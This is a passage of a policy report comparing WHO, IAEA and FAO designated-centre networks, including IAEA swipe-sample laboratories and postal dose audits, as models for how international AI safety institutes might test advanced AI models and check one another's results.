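# Networks of designated expert centres as a model for international AI safety assessment

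## What is a designated expert centre, and what problem would such centres solve for AI?

A designated expert centre is an existing institution, usually a university department, hospital or government laboratory, that an international body formally names for a limited time to do specified technical work for it. The institution keeps its own staff, budget and director. The largest network belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, whose centres are called "WHO collaborating centres". In *WHO Collaborating Centres*, Doherty, Tuler and colleagues (2026) count over 800 of them in more than 80 countries. All four authors work for WHO, and one is its Director-General. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also name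 such centres.

Advanced AI presents governments with the kind of problem these networks exist to handle. Companies in a handful of countries build the most capable models and sell them almost everywhere. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or behaves differently in the local language, needs an AI evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Such a test takes specialist staff, computing power and access to the model, sometimes in a version the company does not offer to the public. It also takes skill in elicitation, which means prompting and equipping a model so that the test shows its full ability, because a badly prompted model can look weaker than it is.

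Few governments have all of this. Those that do mostly work through an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, though its official name may differ (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute). The British institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the international network of such institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list is only a rough guide to which governments have the capacity, since membership does not prove that an institute can test a leading model from start to finish, and bodies outside the network, in China for example, test models too. Governments without this capacity have to rely on the developer's own tests or on those of a foreign institute.

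A foreign AI safety institute's test result may not persuade a government. The institute's own government may want its AI companies to do well, and the institute may have promised a developer to keep part of its method secret. It may also have run the test under different conditions from those that matter to the government receiving the result. *Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society from shortly before the institutes' first joint meeting in November 2024, describes how recognising one another's evaluations would help. A model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all of them, and developers would avoid the cost of repeating the test. The article also lists obstacles, including different national priorities, different regulations and the difficulty of handling sensitive data.

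Access to the models has become less of an obstacle. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but the results still have to be made useful. A government that did none of the testing itself needs, at the very least, a reason to believe the results.

Governments are therefore short of both the capacity to test models and grounds for trusting other people's tests. Designated centres would help with capacity fairly directly, because an institute that can test models would do so for governments that cannot. They would help with trust only if somebody also checked their work.

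### Four ways to organise international expertise

Governments that want shared technical expertise have organised it in four main ways.

An international body can run its own laboratory, as WHO does, for example, with the International Agency for Research on Cancer in Lyon. The scientists work for an international employer, so no single government can give them instructions. But member states have to pay for the building, equipment and salaries for as long as the laboratory exists, and a laboratory that tested AI models would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

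An international body can instead designate national centres, as WHO did with its influenza centre in London. The staff and equipment already exist, and someone else usually keeps paying for them. In return, the body gives up direct control. It can agree a work plan with a centre and decline to renew its designation, but it cannot hire or dismiss the scientists, who still work for a national institution with its own interests.

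States can also sign a treaty that gives inspectors a right of entry. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons make agreements that let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material and facilities. A treaty inspectorate can demand access, which neither a laboratory nor a network of centres can do. It is also the hardest arrangement to set up, because each state has to consent to inspection, and no comparable treaty exists for AI models.

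Finally, national agencies can agree to work together without a treaty or an international body above them. The AI institutes' network is an informal club of this kind. Such clubs form quickly. Governments launched this one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco six months later. But the members have few obligations to one another. The Future Society warned in *Safer together* that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could cause institutes to stop collaborating, which would harm any institute that relied on a partner in a critical area of safety.

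These arrangements can exist side by side. The IAEA sends out inspectors, runs laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and designates collaborating centres. So choosing designated centres for AI would not rule out a later treaty or a small central laboratory to check the centres' results.

A club of AI institutes that wanted to become a network of designated centres would first need a body to designate them. The Future Society, a think tank, proposed a secretariat for the AI institutes' network and compared three versions of it. The secretariat could rotate among the members, but its priorities would shift and institutional memory would be lost. One country could host it permanently, but the other members might suspect bias. Or an intergovernmental organisation could host it, such as the UN or the OECD, a policy research organisation of mostly rich countries. This would bring in countries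 without their own institute, but The Future Society expected slower decisions and less attention to the risks of the most advanced models. Only an intergovernmental host would be in a position similar to that of WHO or the IAEA.

### Where designation came from

Designation grew out of a measurement problem in medicine. At the end of the nineteenth century, scientists learned to make diphtheria antitoxin, a serum from horse blood. *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* recounts that production succeeded in France but yielded an ineffective product in England, which people at the time blamed on weak serum. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich proposed keeping one standard preparation, measured in units, and comparing every later batch with it. In the 1920s, the British physiologist Henry Dale applied the same idea to other products, including insulin.

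A standard only helps the people who share it. The Spectator (1929) reported that doctors were often unsure of a product's potency because the units for measuring a serum varied from country to country. It also described the history of salvarsan, a syphilis drug that Ehrlich had discovered. An institute in Frankfurt had safeguarded the purity of the whole output, but during the First World War other countries had to make the drug in large quantities themselves, and each developed its own tests.

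The League of Nations, the intergovernmental organisation that came before the UN, took up the problem through a Commission on Biological Standardization, which had national laboratories hold the standards on everyone's behalf. The standard diphtheria serum went to the Danish State Serum Institute in Copenhagen, which served as the League's central laboratory for sera. Laboratories in London and Washington kept the standards for insulin and pituitary extract, respectively, and Frankfurt's standard for salvarsan was accepted internationally. These institutions were early examples of reference laboratories, whose measurements or materials other laboratories use to check their own.

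Laboratories did not agree completely even when they shared a standard. For at least one of the League's standards, their results were good enough for routine work but varied more than the experts thought they should. In 1934 the commission drew up a research programme to find out how much of the variation it could eliminate, and gave the work to laboratories in Buenos Aires and elsewhere. Testers of AI models are worse off because they have no equivalent of the vial in Copenhagen. The nearest thing would be a fixed model that every institute tested to check its own method.

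WHO inherited the League's approach and extended it from holding standards to watching for disease. The first centre was the World Influenza Centre in London, set up to track influenza worldwide. It began work at the start of 1948 as a joint enterprise of WHO and Britain's Medical Research Council, according to *The World Health Organization (WHO)*, a chapter of the UN Yearbook for 1948-49. WHO did not formally come into being until 7 April of that year, and an Interim Commission of eighteen states ran its affairs until then.

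WHO could have relied on its own staff and institutions instead. Its constitution lets the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of its member states, promote research through WHO's own staff, through institutions that WHO sets up, or by cooperating with institutions in the member states. WHO had already begun setting up its own institutions by February 1949, when it opened a Tuberculosis Research Office in Copenhagen. The office worked with UNICEF, the UN children's fund, to evaluate mass vaccination campaigns in Europe, North Africa and Asia.

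That summer the second World Health Assembly, meeting in Rome, resolved that WHO should not "establish under its own auspices, international research institutions", and that "assisting, coordinating and making use of the activities of existing institutions" was the best way to advance research. Both passages appear in *Global Collaborations*, a history by NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on safety at work. Sources differ on which resolutions contain the policy. Doherty and colleagues cite WHA2.15, of 30 June 1949, while NIOSH cites WHA2.19 and WHA2.32.

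WHO (2026) still presents the 1949 decision as the origin of its collaborating centres. Doherty and colleagues write that WHO has applied the policy consistently ever since, but the Health Assembly founded the cancer research agency in Lyon in 1965, so the policy is better described as a strong default. It also suits an organisation with little money, because WHO does not pay institutions for accepting the title and the centres normally cover the cost of their work for it. Doherty and colleagues describe the network as WHO's largest source of in-kind contributions, meaning work, equipment or services given instead of money.

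### The terms

Designation is the formal act by which an international body names an institution as its centre. At WHO, the Director-General does this. The terms of reference are the written list of what the centre will do for that body. The host institution is the university, ministry or institute that employs the centre's staff and pays its running costs. For example, the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research institute, hosts the London influenza centre, now called the Worldwide Influenza Centre.

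Normative work is the writing of standards, guidelines and recommendations, and WHO assigns it to different people from those who do measurement. For vaccines and other biological medicines, according to *Report of the fourth conference on next-generation sequencing*, eight collaborating centres and four custodian laboratories support the work on standards, while an Expert Committee on Biological Standardization makes the decisions and recommendations. Its members are scientists from national regulators, public health bodies, research institutes and universities. The same distinction applies to AI. An institute that measures how well a model writes malicious code is evaluating it, while a committee that decides how much of that ability is too much for public release is doing normative work, which needs authority that technical skill alone does not provide.

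A body is captured when a company or government with a stake in its judgements steers them. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because a centre that depends on a company for money, or for the material it studies, may grow reluctant to offend it. The dependence is unusually close in AI, because testers need the developer's cooperation to examine a model before its release. *Safer together* therefore recommends that AI safety institutes use the companies' expertise and access while guarding against industry capture. Governments can also steer a centre's judgements, and every AI safety institute is part of a government.

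Under mutual recognition, parties agree to accept one another's test results without repeating the tests. The Future Society listed this among the benefits that closer collaboration between the AI institutes could bring. Mutual recognition is separate from designation. Institutes designated by an international body could still repeat one another's tests, and two governments could recognise each other's results without such a body.

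### The question for the AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 and took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the network's first guidance document on best practice. National governments set up all of the members except one, which the European Union set up, and no international body has designated any of them.

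Whether institutes that test AI models should become designated centres, for all or some of their work, depends partly on how designation has gone elsewhere. The relevant questions are how carefully WHO, the IAEA and FAO choose their centres and check their results, who pays, how far companies and governments have influenced the work, and how a centre's findings become international standards. Nobody has tested the four arrangements against one another, so the evidence consists mostly of rules, evaluations of single networks and documented cases. The answer also depends on whether two institutes that test the same AI model can get the same result, which the history of medicine cannot settle.

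## How does an institution become a WHO collaborating centre, and what may it do?

A member of WHO's staff has to propose an institution as a collaborating centre after the two have already worked together; the institution cannot simply apply. The proposal then goes through a long chain of reviews. The rules are in WHO's staff manual and in a shorter guide for the centres (WHO, 2017). WHO gives the title to get particular work done, and stresses in both documents that it is not an award for excellence.

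### Who can be chosen

WHO's rules allow ministries, universities, academies, research institutes and hospitals to become collaborating centres. WHO normally designates only the department or laboratory that works with it, and the host institution stays legally responsible. Companies, philanthropic foundations, professional associations and similar membership bodies are not eligible, nor are networks and partnerships. Two institutions cannot share one designation. Intergovernmental organisations are also ineligible because WHO consults the national authorities of a centre's country, and these organisations have no national authorities.

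Under WHO's rules, most members of the AI institutes' network would qualify because they are parts of national governments. The European Union's member might not, and the network could not be designated as a group.

An eligible institution must also meet eight criteria:

- high scientific and technical standing, at home and abroad
- a prominent place in the country's health, scientific or educational structures
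- good scientific leadership and enough well-qualified staff
- stable staffing, activity and funding
- strong working relationships with other institutions, nationally and internationally
- the ability and readiness to contribute to WHO's programmes, alone and in networks
- technical and geographical relevance to WHO's priorities
- at least two years of successful joint work with WHO.

Most of these criteria are matters of judgement, since WHO sets no minimum number of staff or publications. It tells its officials to interpret them so that they do not disadvantage institutions in developing countries. Even so, well-established institutions will find it easier to show stable funding and a prominent national position.

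The two years of joint work let WHO see how an institution performs before designating it. Only work with WHO counts towards this requirement. Under a similar rule, the AI safety institutes' work with one another since 2024 would not count towards designation by another body.

### From proposal to designation

The process starts with a "responsible officer", the WHO official who will manage the relationship. The officer has to explain which WHO programme needs the centre and why a looser arrangement would not be enough. WHO's 2017 guide ruled out applications from institutions, while the manual only discourages them. Under the manual, WHO forwards any applications it receives to the relevant department and commits only to replying courteously.

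Once a coordinator has cleared the idea, the officer and the institution fill in the designation form together. It contains a profile of the institution, the terms of reference in one-sentence points, and a workplan of specific activities. The two sides must plan the activities jointly, and each activity must have a concrete deliverable. Work that the institution would do anyway or that is of purely local interest does not qualify. If WHO approves the proposal, the form becomes the binding agreement between WHO and the institution.

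Under WHO's manual, the form then goes through a series of reviews. Coordinators check it first, and another official looks for conflicts of interest, chiefly links with companies. Next, a "technical counterpart" who works on the same subject in a different WHO office reviews it, so a regional office normally reviews a proposal from Geneva and vice versa. The responsible officer's director, a more senior manager and the Director-General's office then review it. The Director-General gives provisional approval, and the regional director consults the national authorities. If they agree, or do not reply by the deadline, the approval becomes final and the institution holds the title for four years.

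A ministry's silence counts as consent, so a slow ministry cannot hold up a designation indefinitely, though one that objects can apparently still stop it. Even so, WHO says the process takes six months at the fastest, so at least two and a half years usually pass between the first joint work and designation.

Apart from the national authorities, everyone who reviews a proposal works for WHO. No step requires an outside scientist to examine the institution's work, or a laboratory to pass a proficiency test, in which it analyses samples whose content the organiser already knows. WHO relies on the institution's reputation and on what WHO staff saw during the joint work. That is probably enough for a centre that runs training courses, but it is a weaker basis for trusting measurements that other countries cannot repeat.

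### What a centre may not do

Centres collect data, standardise methods, supply reference materials, train people, help in outbreaks and take part in WHO-led research. WHO excludes several other kinds of work, and each exclusion has a drawback.

A centre may not advise member states on policy or legislation as part of its work for WHO. WHO classes such advice as one of its own core functions, and if hundreds of centres gave it, governments could easily receive contradictory recommendations under WHO's name. The drawback is that the people who know the evidence best cannot recommend, on WHO's behalf, what governments should do about it. A ministry that wants such advice must ask WHO's own staff, or ask the institution for an opinion that does not carry WHO's name.

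A centre may not represent WHO or manage anything on its behalf. It needs permission each time it wants to use WHO's name or emblem for a new purpose, and the emblem must be smaller than the institution's own logo. Its brochures must state that they are not WHO publications, and its staff may never put the emblem on their business cards. These rules make it harder for a university to pass off its own opinions as WHO's. They also reduce the public recognition that centres get for work they mostly fund themselves.

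WHO also excludes centres from its technical advisory groups, which assess evidence and advise the organisation. The manual does not explain why, but one effect is that an institution does not help judge its own results. The groups may also lose the chance to question the people who made the measurements. The separation is not complete in practice, since the centres that work on drug-resistant infections had their own session at a 2024 meeting of WHO's advisory group on that subject.

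WHO also keeps control of research that could harm people. A centre cannot include its own clinical trials in its workplan, and WHO's ethics committee may have to review a study even if another ethics committee has already approved it. The second review gives WHO and the participants some protection but takes extra time.

The near-fixed workplan is the restriction that would matter most for AI. The terms of reference and the workplan generally cannot change during the four years. The officer, the technical counterpart and the institution can agree on minor updates, but a major change may require a new designation. This rule stops either side from adding work that nobody has reviewed, including work that a company might have an interest in. A near-fixed workplan suits a laboratory that tracks the same bacteria year after year, but a four-year workplan for testing AI models that began in December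 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would run until December 2026.

### Keeping the title and losing it

Each centre reports to WHO every year on its work under its workplan. Before any renewal, the responsible officer reviews the centre's performance and decides whether WHO still needs it. WHO asks its programmes to consider the quality and timeliness of the work and the centre's ability to work internationally. The officer may have proposed the partnership and so have a reason to be lenient, but the officer's opinion does not settle the renewal, because the technical counterpart and the officer's director also review it.

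WHO's public database gives each collaborating centre's terms of reference, its expiry date and the name of the responsible officer, according to *WHO collaborating centres database* (2019), a page from the International Occupational Hygiene Association. The page does not list annual reports among the database's contents. A government deciding whether to rely on a centre can therefore look up what the centre agreed to do, but not how well it performed.

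WHO can renew a title for up to four years at a time. The regional director decides, and WHO informs the national authorities without consulting them again. The officer should begin the renewal six to nine months before the expiry date and cannot begin it in the last month. If no approval has come by the expiry date, the title lapses, even if a renewal is under way. The one exception is a two-month extension to finish the procedure, which the Director-General's office can grant in exceptional circumstances. Either side can end a designation early by giving three months' notice.

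Because designations lapse automatically, WHO can easily drop a weak centre without accusing it of anything. But a good centre can also lose its title because of late paperwork. The title belongs to the institution, so a scientist who moves to another university cannot take it along, and the new university has to go through the whole procedure. Still, some centres last for decades. WHO's list includes one for obesity prevention at Deakin University in Australia, first designated in 2003 and renewed in 2020.

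*Strengthening global health cooperation* (Achab and Saraceno, 2025) reports that 2,267 centres had lost the title by February 2020. This is a running total since WHO was founded, so it does not by itself show that the network has shrunk, although Achab and Saraceno treat it as a sign of decline. WHO had 822 centres in 2019, according to *Building the evidence base for global health policy* (Jakab, Selbie and colleagues, 2021), and still has over 800. If the 2,267 and 822 figures are comparable, nearly three quarters of all the centres WHO ever designated have lost the title. That turnover is not very surprising, since each title ends after four years unless it is renewed.

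Achab and Saraceno mention two possible explanations. WHO may have reduced the number of centres deliberately, to remove overlaps or spread them more evenly around the world, or the conditions of collaboration may have been too poor for some centres to continue. To examine the second explanation, they interviewed 13 of the 46 centre directors they had invited. Ten said they lacked the means to act, such as resources or information. Five complained of cumbersome rules, five said that their host institution left the centre out of its strategic plans, and four felt that their WHO counterparts gave them too little recognition. But these directors all ran centres that still had the title, so their answers are only indirect evidence of why other centres stopped.

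WHO's own staff have different complaints. For the *Assessment of World Health Organization Collaborating Centres in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (2017), responsible officers answered a questionnaire about the centres they managed. They reported weak communication, weak technical capacity and differences between what centres had planned and what they did. They also said centres tended to carry on with their regular activities, which the workplan rules are meant to prevent. WHO's *Collaborating for health* acknowledges that partnerships in the Western Pacific region had sometimes been vague or out of step with WHO's priorities. After a meeting of 135 centres in Manila in 2014, WHO began matching terms of reference more closely to its workplans.

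In 2020 WHO published an evaluation of its work with the centres worldwide. According to WHO's *Thematic evaluations*, it aimed to examine how relevant, effective and efficient the centres' contribution to WHO's objectives was. Jakab and colleagues report that a lack of resources was the most common problem in the evaluators' survey of centre heads, named by 57%. The evaluators also acknowledged that centres in low- and middle-income countries had distinct needs and needed tailored technical support.

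Their recommendations were largely about WHO's own management. A list by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2021), which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas, includes a strategic framework for working with the centres, a communication plan, more publicity for the centres' contributions, and a better online system for handling designations. PAHO had already introduced a workplan template and a tool for checking that a centre's work matched the organisation's mandates. Measures like these could reduce the vagueness that WHO's officers had complained about, but they would not bring the centres more money.

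### Where the centres are

Jakab and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the centres in 2019 were in 22 countries, 13 of them high-income. The United States had 80 and China 66, while all of Africa had 35, 14 of them in South Africa. WHO's African Region, which leaves out several countries in the north of the continent, had 3% of the centres.

Part of the reason is that WHO has fewer institutions to choose from there. Up to 15 countries in the African Region had no readily identifiable national public health institute. But Jakab and colleagues also say that centres have to justify spending their own resources on global work, so the title often goes to elite universities in rich countries, which have the resources to do so. They suggest that a commitment to helping poorer institutions should be a key part of gaining the title.

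### From single centres to a network

Designation creates a relationship between a centre and WHO, but does not necessarily connect the centre to the others. When six centres from WHO's Eastern Mediterranean Region met in the 1990s, many did not know what most of the others could do, or even that they existed, according to *Regional Conference on Emerging Infectious Diseases Sparks Plan for Increased Collaboration*. WHO now encourages its departments to link centres that work on the same subject, which it considers cost-effective and an extra incentive for the centres. These networks can also include nongovernmental organisations and other members without a designation, so a body that is not eligible for designation can still contribute.

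WHO's network of collaborating centres on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them, is a well-documented example. WHO set it up in 2016 to support GLASS, a global surveillance system launched a year earlier to collect countries' data on resistance in a common form. *Surveillance of antimicrobial resistance by a global network of WHO collaborating centres* (Harant, Zanuzdana et al., 2026) describes the network's growth from 18 institutions in 2016 to 36 in 20 countries by 2025. WHO invites new members based on their expertise and existing cooperation with the network, and each centre keeps its own terms of reference.

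WHO's antimicrobial resistance department coordinates the work jointly with a centre that changes from time to time. Sweden's public health agency took the first turn, from 2016 to 2019, followed by the Robert Koch Institute in Berlin until 2024 and then by a state pathology service in New South Wales, Australia. All three are in high-income countries. WHO's department provides the continuity that The Future Society feared a rotating secretariat for the AI institutes would lack. A group without a permanent central body could not easily copy this arrangement.

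The members divide the work by subject. In 2024, 11 of the 36 centres worked on diagnostics and laboratories, nine on monitoring antimicrobial use and six on fungal infections, and some worked in several areas. Twenty-eight also supported countries directly. They helped write the GLASS manuals, developed methods for detecting particular kinds of resistance, trained laboratory staff and assessed national surveillance systems on site.

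Membership is as uneven as in the wider system. Europe has 14 of the centres and the Americas have ten, six of them in the United States. The African Region has one, in Johannesburg, and the Eastern Mediterranean Region has one. Harant and colleagues report that the share in low- and middle-income countries fell from 28% to 22% as the network grew, but the counts they give, five of 18 and ten of 36, are both 28%. Either way, doubling the network did not make it more representative. WHO mostly recruits institutions that already cooperate with the network, which probably helps to maintain this pattern.

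Harant and colleagues evaluated the network using workplans, annual reports and structured meetings with every centre. They concluded that it had contributed meaningfully to surveillance, and recommended better tracking of results, more members from poorer countries and smaller groups for particular subjects and regions. All of the evaluators work for WHO or for institutions in the network, so this is a self-assessment, though a fairly candid one.

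The number of countries and territories enrolled in GLASS to report on resistance rose from 31 in 2016 to 130 in 2024, but the proportion of enrolled countries that submitted usable data varied between regions. Harant and colleagues could not determine how far the centres were responsible for the increase. Countries might have joined anyway, since governments had agreed a global action plan on resistance in 2015. WHO had intended the network to track its outputs, but its members did not document enough of their work to show what difference it had made.

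## How do the IAEA and FAO choose their centres and check laboratories' results?

The IAEA and FAO choose most of their centres much as WHO does. Their staff review an application, look at earlier joint work with the institution and agree a plan with it. Neither agency makes these centres prove that their measurements are right. The IAEA demands proof from the laboratories that analyse samples from nuclear inspections, because a wrong result could lead to a false accusation against a government or let a real violation pass. Governments that rely on somebody else's test of an AI model run a similar risk.

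### The IAEA's collaborating centres

The IAEA began naming collaborating centres in 2004, as a three-year pilot in its department for nuclear sciences and applications. In 2008 its Director General opened the scheme to every department. The scheme is far smaller than WHO's. An IAEA fact sheet listed 37 active centres in August 2019, and Women in Science Africa's *NRF-backed research facility gets Collaborating Centre designation* put the number at 55 about two years later. The total has probably risen since, because the IAEA has kept adding centres for nuclear security (protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage). Nuclear Engineering International reported early in 2026 that there were 15 nuclear security centres.

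The centres do very different kinds of work. Nuclear security centres mostly provide training and technical expertise. An older IAEA list includes a Hungarian food safety office that makes reference materials and the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute, which studies harmful algal blooms.

The IAEA's *Collaborating Centres Scheme Reference Guide* (2024) sets out the rules. An institution must be in a member state, have worked successfully with the IAEA for at least two years and follow nuclear safety and security guidelines where they apply. The IAEA then weighs six criteria:

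- scientific and technical standing
- relevance to the IAEA's programme
- the institution's role in its country's nuclear research and its relations with the authorities
- stable staffing, activity and funding
- working relationships with other institutions
- a mandate, relationships and practices compatible with the IAEA's own mandate.

Only the last of these has no close counterpart among WHO's criteria. The procedures differ more. WHO's staff have to propose a centre, whereas an institution that wants the IAEA's title writes to the agency itself. If the IAEA is interested, one of its officers draws up a proposal and work plan with a counterpart at the institution. Once the IAEA approves them, it asks for an endorsement from the country's permanent mission, the diplomatic office that deals with the agency. WHO treats a government's silence as consent, but the IAEA's guide contains no such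 rule, so a slow mission can apparently delay a designation indefinitely.

A centre must help the IAEA in at least one of seven ways, including research, training, analytical services and the standardisation of methods. It normally pays for all of this work itself. The title lasts as long as the work plan requires, usually four years. The centre reports every year, and the IAEA reviews progress after two years, a step that WHO's scheme lacks.

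The IAEA's work plans also seem easier to change than WHO's. Centres can suggest changes for the rest of the term in their annual reports, while a major change at WHO may require a new designation. The IAEA's flexibility would help an institute testing AI models.

A centre loses the title if its agreement expires and the IAEA does not renew it, or if either side ends the agreement with three months' notice. The guide does not name any particular failure for which a centre would lose its title. IAEA staff assess the work from the centre's own reports and keep the assessments internal.

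### FAO's reference centres

FAO designates its centres by subject. Its centres for animal health cover 25 areas, from rabies to vaccine quality. FAO had sixty reference centres in September 2024, according to the proceedings of a conference held that month (FAO, 2025). The number of institutions is probably lower, because one institution can hold several titles. IZSVe, a public veterinary institute in north-eastern Italy, holds five. FAO is still adding subjects, and in November 2026 it announced its first centre for animal nutrition and feed, in China.

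FAO's *Designation process* sets out six steps. The institution applies and declares its interests, and a panel from FAO's technical units evaluates the application. The panel and the institution agree on a work plan, FAO's management approves it in principle, and FAO seeks the endorsement of the country's government. FAO and the institution then sign a letter of designation. FAO normally requires two years of successful joint work, but unlike WHO and the IAEA it can accept less in special circumstances. It may turn down an institution that lacks a leading scientific role, or whose laboratory cannot contain dangerous microbes well enough, and invite it to apply again later.

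FAO has accepted applications at any time of year. From 2027, they will have to arrive between April and June, with exceptions for FAO's priorities, according to its *Application and requirements*.

Two of FAO's choices would matter for AI. First, FAO lets its centres give advice "of a scientific, technical and policy nature", whereas WHO forbids its centres to advise governments on policy in its name. Second, FAO accepts intergovernmental bodies as centres, including the African Union's vaccine centre in Ethiopia, which tests the quality of animal vaccines. WHO excludes such organisations, but FAO's practice shows that a designating body does not have to.

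Under FAO's *Terms and Conditions of the Designation*, a centre gives FAO an agreed number of days of expert work each year without charge and submits an annual report. FAO and the centre review the collaboration together in the middle of the third year. The designation lasts five years. It used to last four, as shown by the records of a centre at Freie Universität Berlin, which FAO designated in 2012 and renewed in 2016 and 2020. Either side can end the arrangement with 30 days' notice, without giving a reason. WHO and the IAEA require three months, so an FAO centre has less protection if its findings make it unpopular.

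FAO's terms deal with outside pressure more directly than the IAEA's guide does. A centre may not accept instructions from any outside authority about its work for FAO, and must tell FAO if anyone tries to give them. It may not use the results commercially, and its title gives it no right to influence FAO's position on a scientific question.

These clauses are hard to enforce. Many of the centres belong to governments, so their scientists must disregard their employer for part of their work. FAO depends on the centres to report any interference, and a laboratory that fears its ministry may prefer to say nothing. An AI safety institute designated on these terms would have the same trouble with its own ministry. The terms also promise the centres full independence from FAO but oblige them to work "with the fullest regard to the interests of the FAO". A centre whose findings embarrassed FAO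 could find it difficult to satisfy both.

FAO's six steps do not require a laboratory to analyse a test sample, but several of its centres run such tests for others. The antimicrobial resistance centres in Denmark, Thailand and the United Kingdom each organise a quality assurance programme for other laboratories. So designation gives these centres the job of checking other laboratories, though FAO chose them largely on their record.

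### Following a swipe sample

IAEA inspectors verify what countries declare about their nuclear material. They also look for undeclared activities by taking environmental samples, mostly wipes of dust from surfaces. The method dates from the early 1990s in Iraq. IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes how inspectors who could not take ordinary samples at a bombed nuclear facility rubbed cotton towels over damaged items and found traces of uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need only a few per cent of it and weapons need far more, so a speck of highly enriched uranium in a plant where the country has declared only reactor fuel needs an explanation.

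Staff at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf pack sampling kits in a clean room and seal them. The inspector opens a kit only at the place of inspection, puts on fresh gloves, wipes several surfaces with cotton swipes and seals the swipes in bags inside another bag. These precautions are necessary because the instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, so dust from the last plant the inspector visited could incriminate the wrong country.

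In Seibersdorf, staff replace the name of the country and the place of collection with a code. They screen the swipes for radioactivity and for the main elements present, then send many of them to national laboratories. According to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, the IAEA's own laboratory can take no more than 20% of the environmental samples, although it handles nearly all the samples of nuclear material.

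The Network of Analytical Laboratories, which does the rest, had 26 qualified laboratories in August 2025, according to the IAEA. They are in 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and at the European Commission. UKNNL (2026) lists the British members as its own laboratory at Preston and one at Aldermaston. Britain also designs its nuclear warheads at Aldermaston. Weapons laboratories know a lot about traces of weapons material, but their governments may have a strong interest in the results when a rival is inspected.

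The code makes it harder for a laboratory to favour or harm a particular country, though an expert may still guess a sample's origin from its composition. AI testers would find it even harder to work blind, because they usually know which company's model they are testing.

The laboratories use two main types of analysis, often in parallel. In bulk analysis, they dissolve a whole swipe and measure the total amount and average composition of the uranium and plutonium on it. In particle analysis, they measure individual grains. This can reveal a few grains of highly enriched uranium among thousands of ordinary ones, even when those few barely change the average.

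A laboratory must qualify before the IAEA sends it real samples; the University of Western Australia did so in 2012, according to Microscopy Australia. The IAEA then mixes unidentified control samples with the coded swipes, so laboratories cannot take special care over them, and compares the results with its own standards. It also organises regular comparisons in which laboratories measure the same material using the main techniques.

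Two laboratories can disagree about a swipe without either having made a mistake, because two pieces of cotton wiped across the same wall can pick up different grains, and a bulk average can differ from the result for one particle. IAEA analysts therefore compare the findings with the laboratories' control results and with what the country has declared. If doubt remains, the IAEA can have another swipe from the same place analysed or send inspectors back for more. The IAEA always draws the conclusion about a country itself, and the laboratories do not vote on it. It does not routinely publish how often its laboratories disagree, so outsiders cannot quantify the network's reliability.

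The IAEA can run these checks because it has its own laboratory and specialists. A body that wanted to check AI safety institutes in the same way would need technical staff, not just a small secretariat to process designation forms. The staff would have to prepare models whose abilities they had already established, called control models, and judge the institutes' reports on them.

Strict checks also limit who can take part. None of the 13 countries in the network is in Africa. A much looser IAEA network measures radioactivity in the environment and prepares for emergencies. The IAEA's *Analytical Laboratories for the Measurement of Environmental Radioactivity (ALMERA) Network Membership List* (2026) includes 201 laboratories in 90 countries as of March 2026. Members can show their competence in proficiency tests that the IAEA organises. Laboratories must take part in such tests to be accredited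 under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A network like this can help weaker laboratories improve, but membership alone is a poor reason to trust a contested result.

### Checking radiation doses by post

Hospitals that treat cancer with radiation must deliver the intended dose, because too little may let the tumour survive and too much can injure the patient. A badly calibrated machine can give every patient the wrong dose, and the hospital may not notice because it checks the machine with its own instruments.

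In 1976 the IAEA and WHO set up a network of national laboratories for dosimetry, the measurement of radiation doses, to deal with part of this problem. These laboratories compare their instruments with a more accurate standard, held by the IAEA or by one of a few leading measurement institutes, and then calibrate the instruments of hospitals in their own countries. This links each hospital's measurements to the same international standard. Governments nominate the laboratories, and the IAEA checks them by posting them small radiation detectors.

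The two agencies have offered a similar postal check to hospitals since 1969. The hospital places detectors in water, which absorbs radiation much as the body does, and gives them a dose that it calculates as it would for a patient. It then posts them back with a note of the intended dose, and the IAEA measures the dose they received. A hospital passes if the two figures differ by no more than 5%, while the limit for dosimetry laboratories is 3.5%.

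About half of the results were within the limit in the programme's early years, compared with more than nine in ten now. When a hospital fails, the IAEA helps it look for the error and sends new detectors. If the difference persists, an expert may visit. The audits probably account for some of the improvement, since hospitals that have taken part before tend to do better than newcomers, but equipment and training have also improved over the decades. The results do not represent all the world's hospitals, because participation is voluntary and many richer countries run their own audits.

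The postal check costs little and tests the whole procedure, including the staff's calculations. It works because everybody agrees what the right answer is and the IAEA can measure it more accurately than the hospital.

### Animal diseases and the escape from Pirbright

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body that writes standards for animal health and trade, had 274 reference laboratories for 109 diseases in 40 countries at the time of FAO's 2024 conference. These laboratories develop and validate diagnostic tests, advise countries and run proficiency tests for other laboratories. An institution can be both a WOAH reference laboratory and an FAO reference centre.

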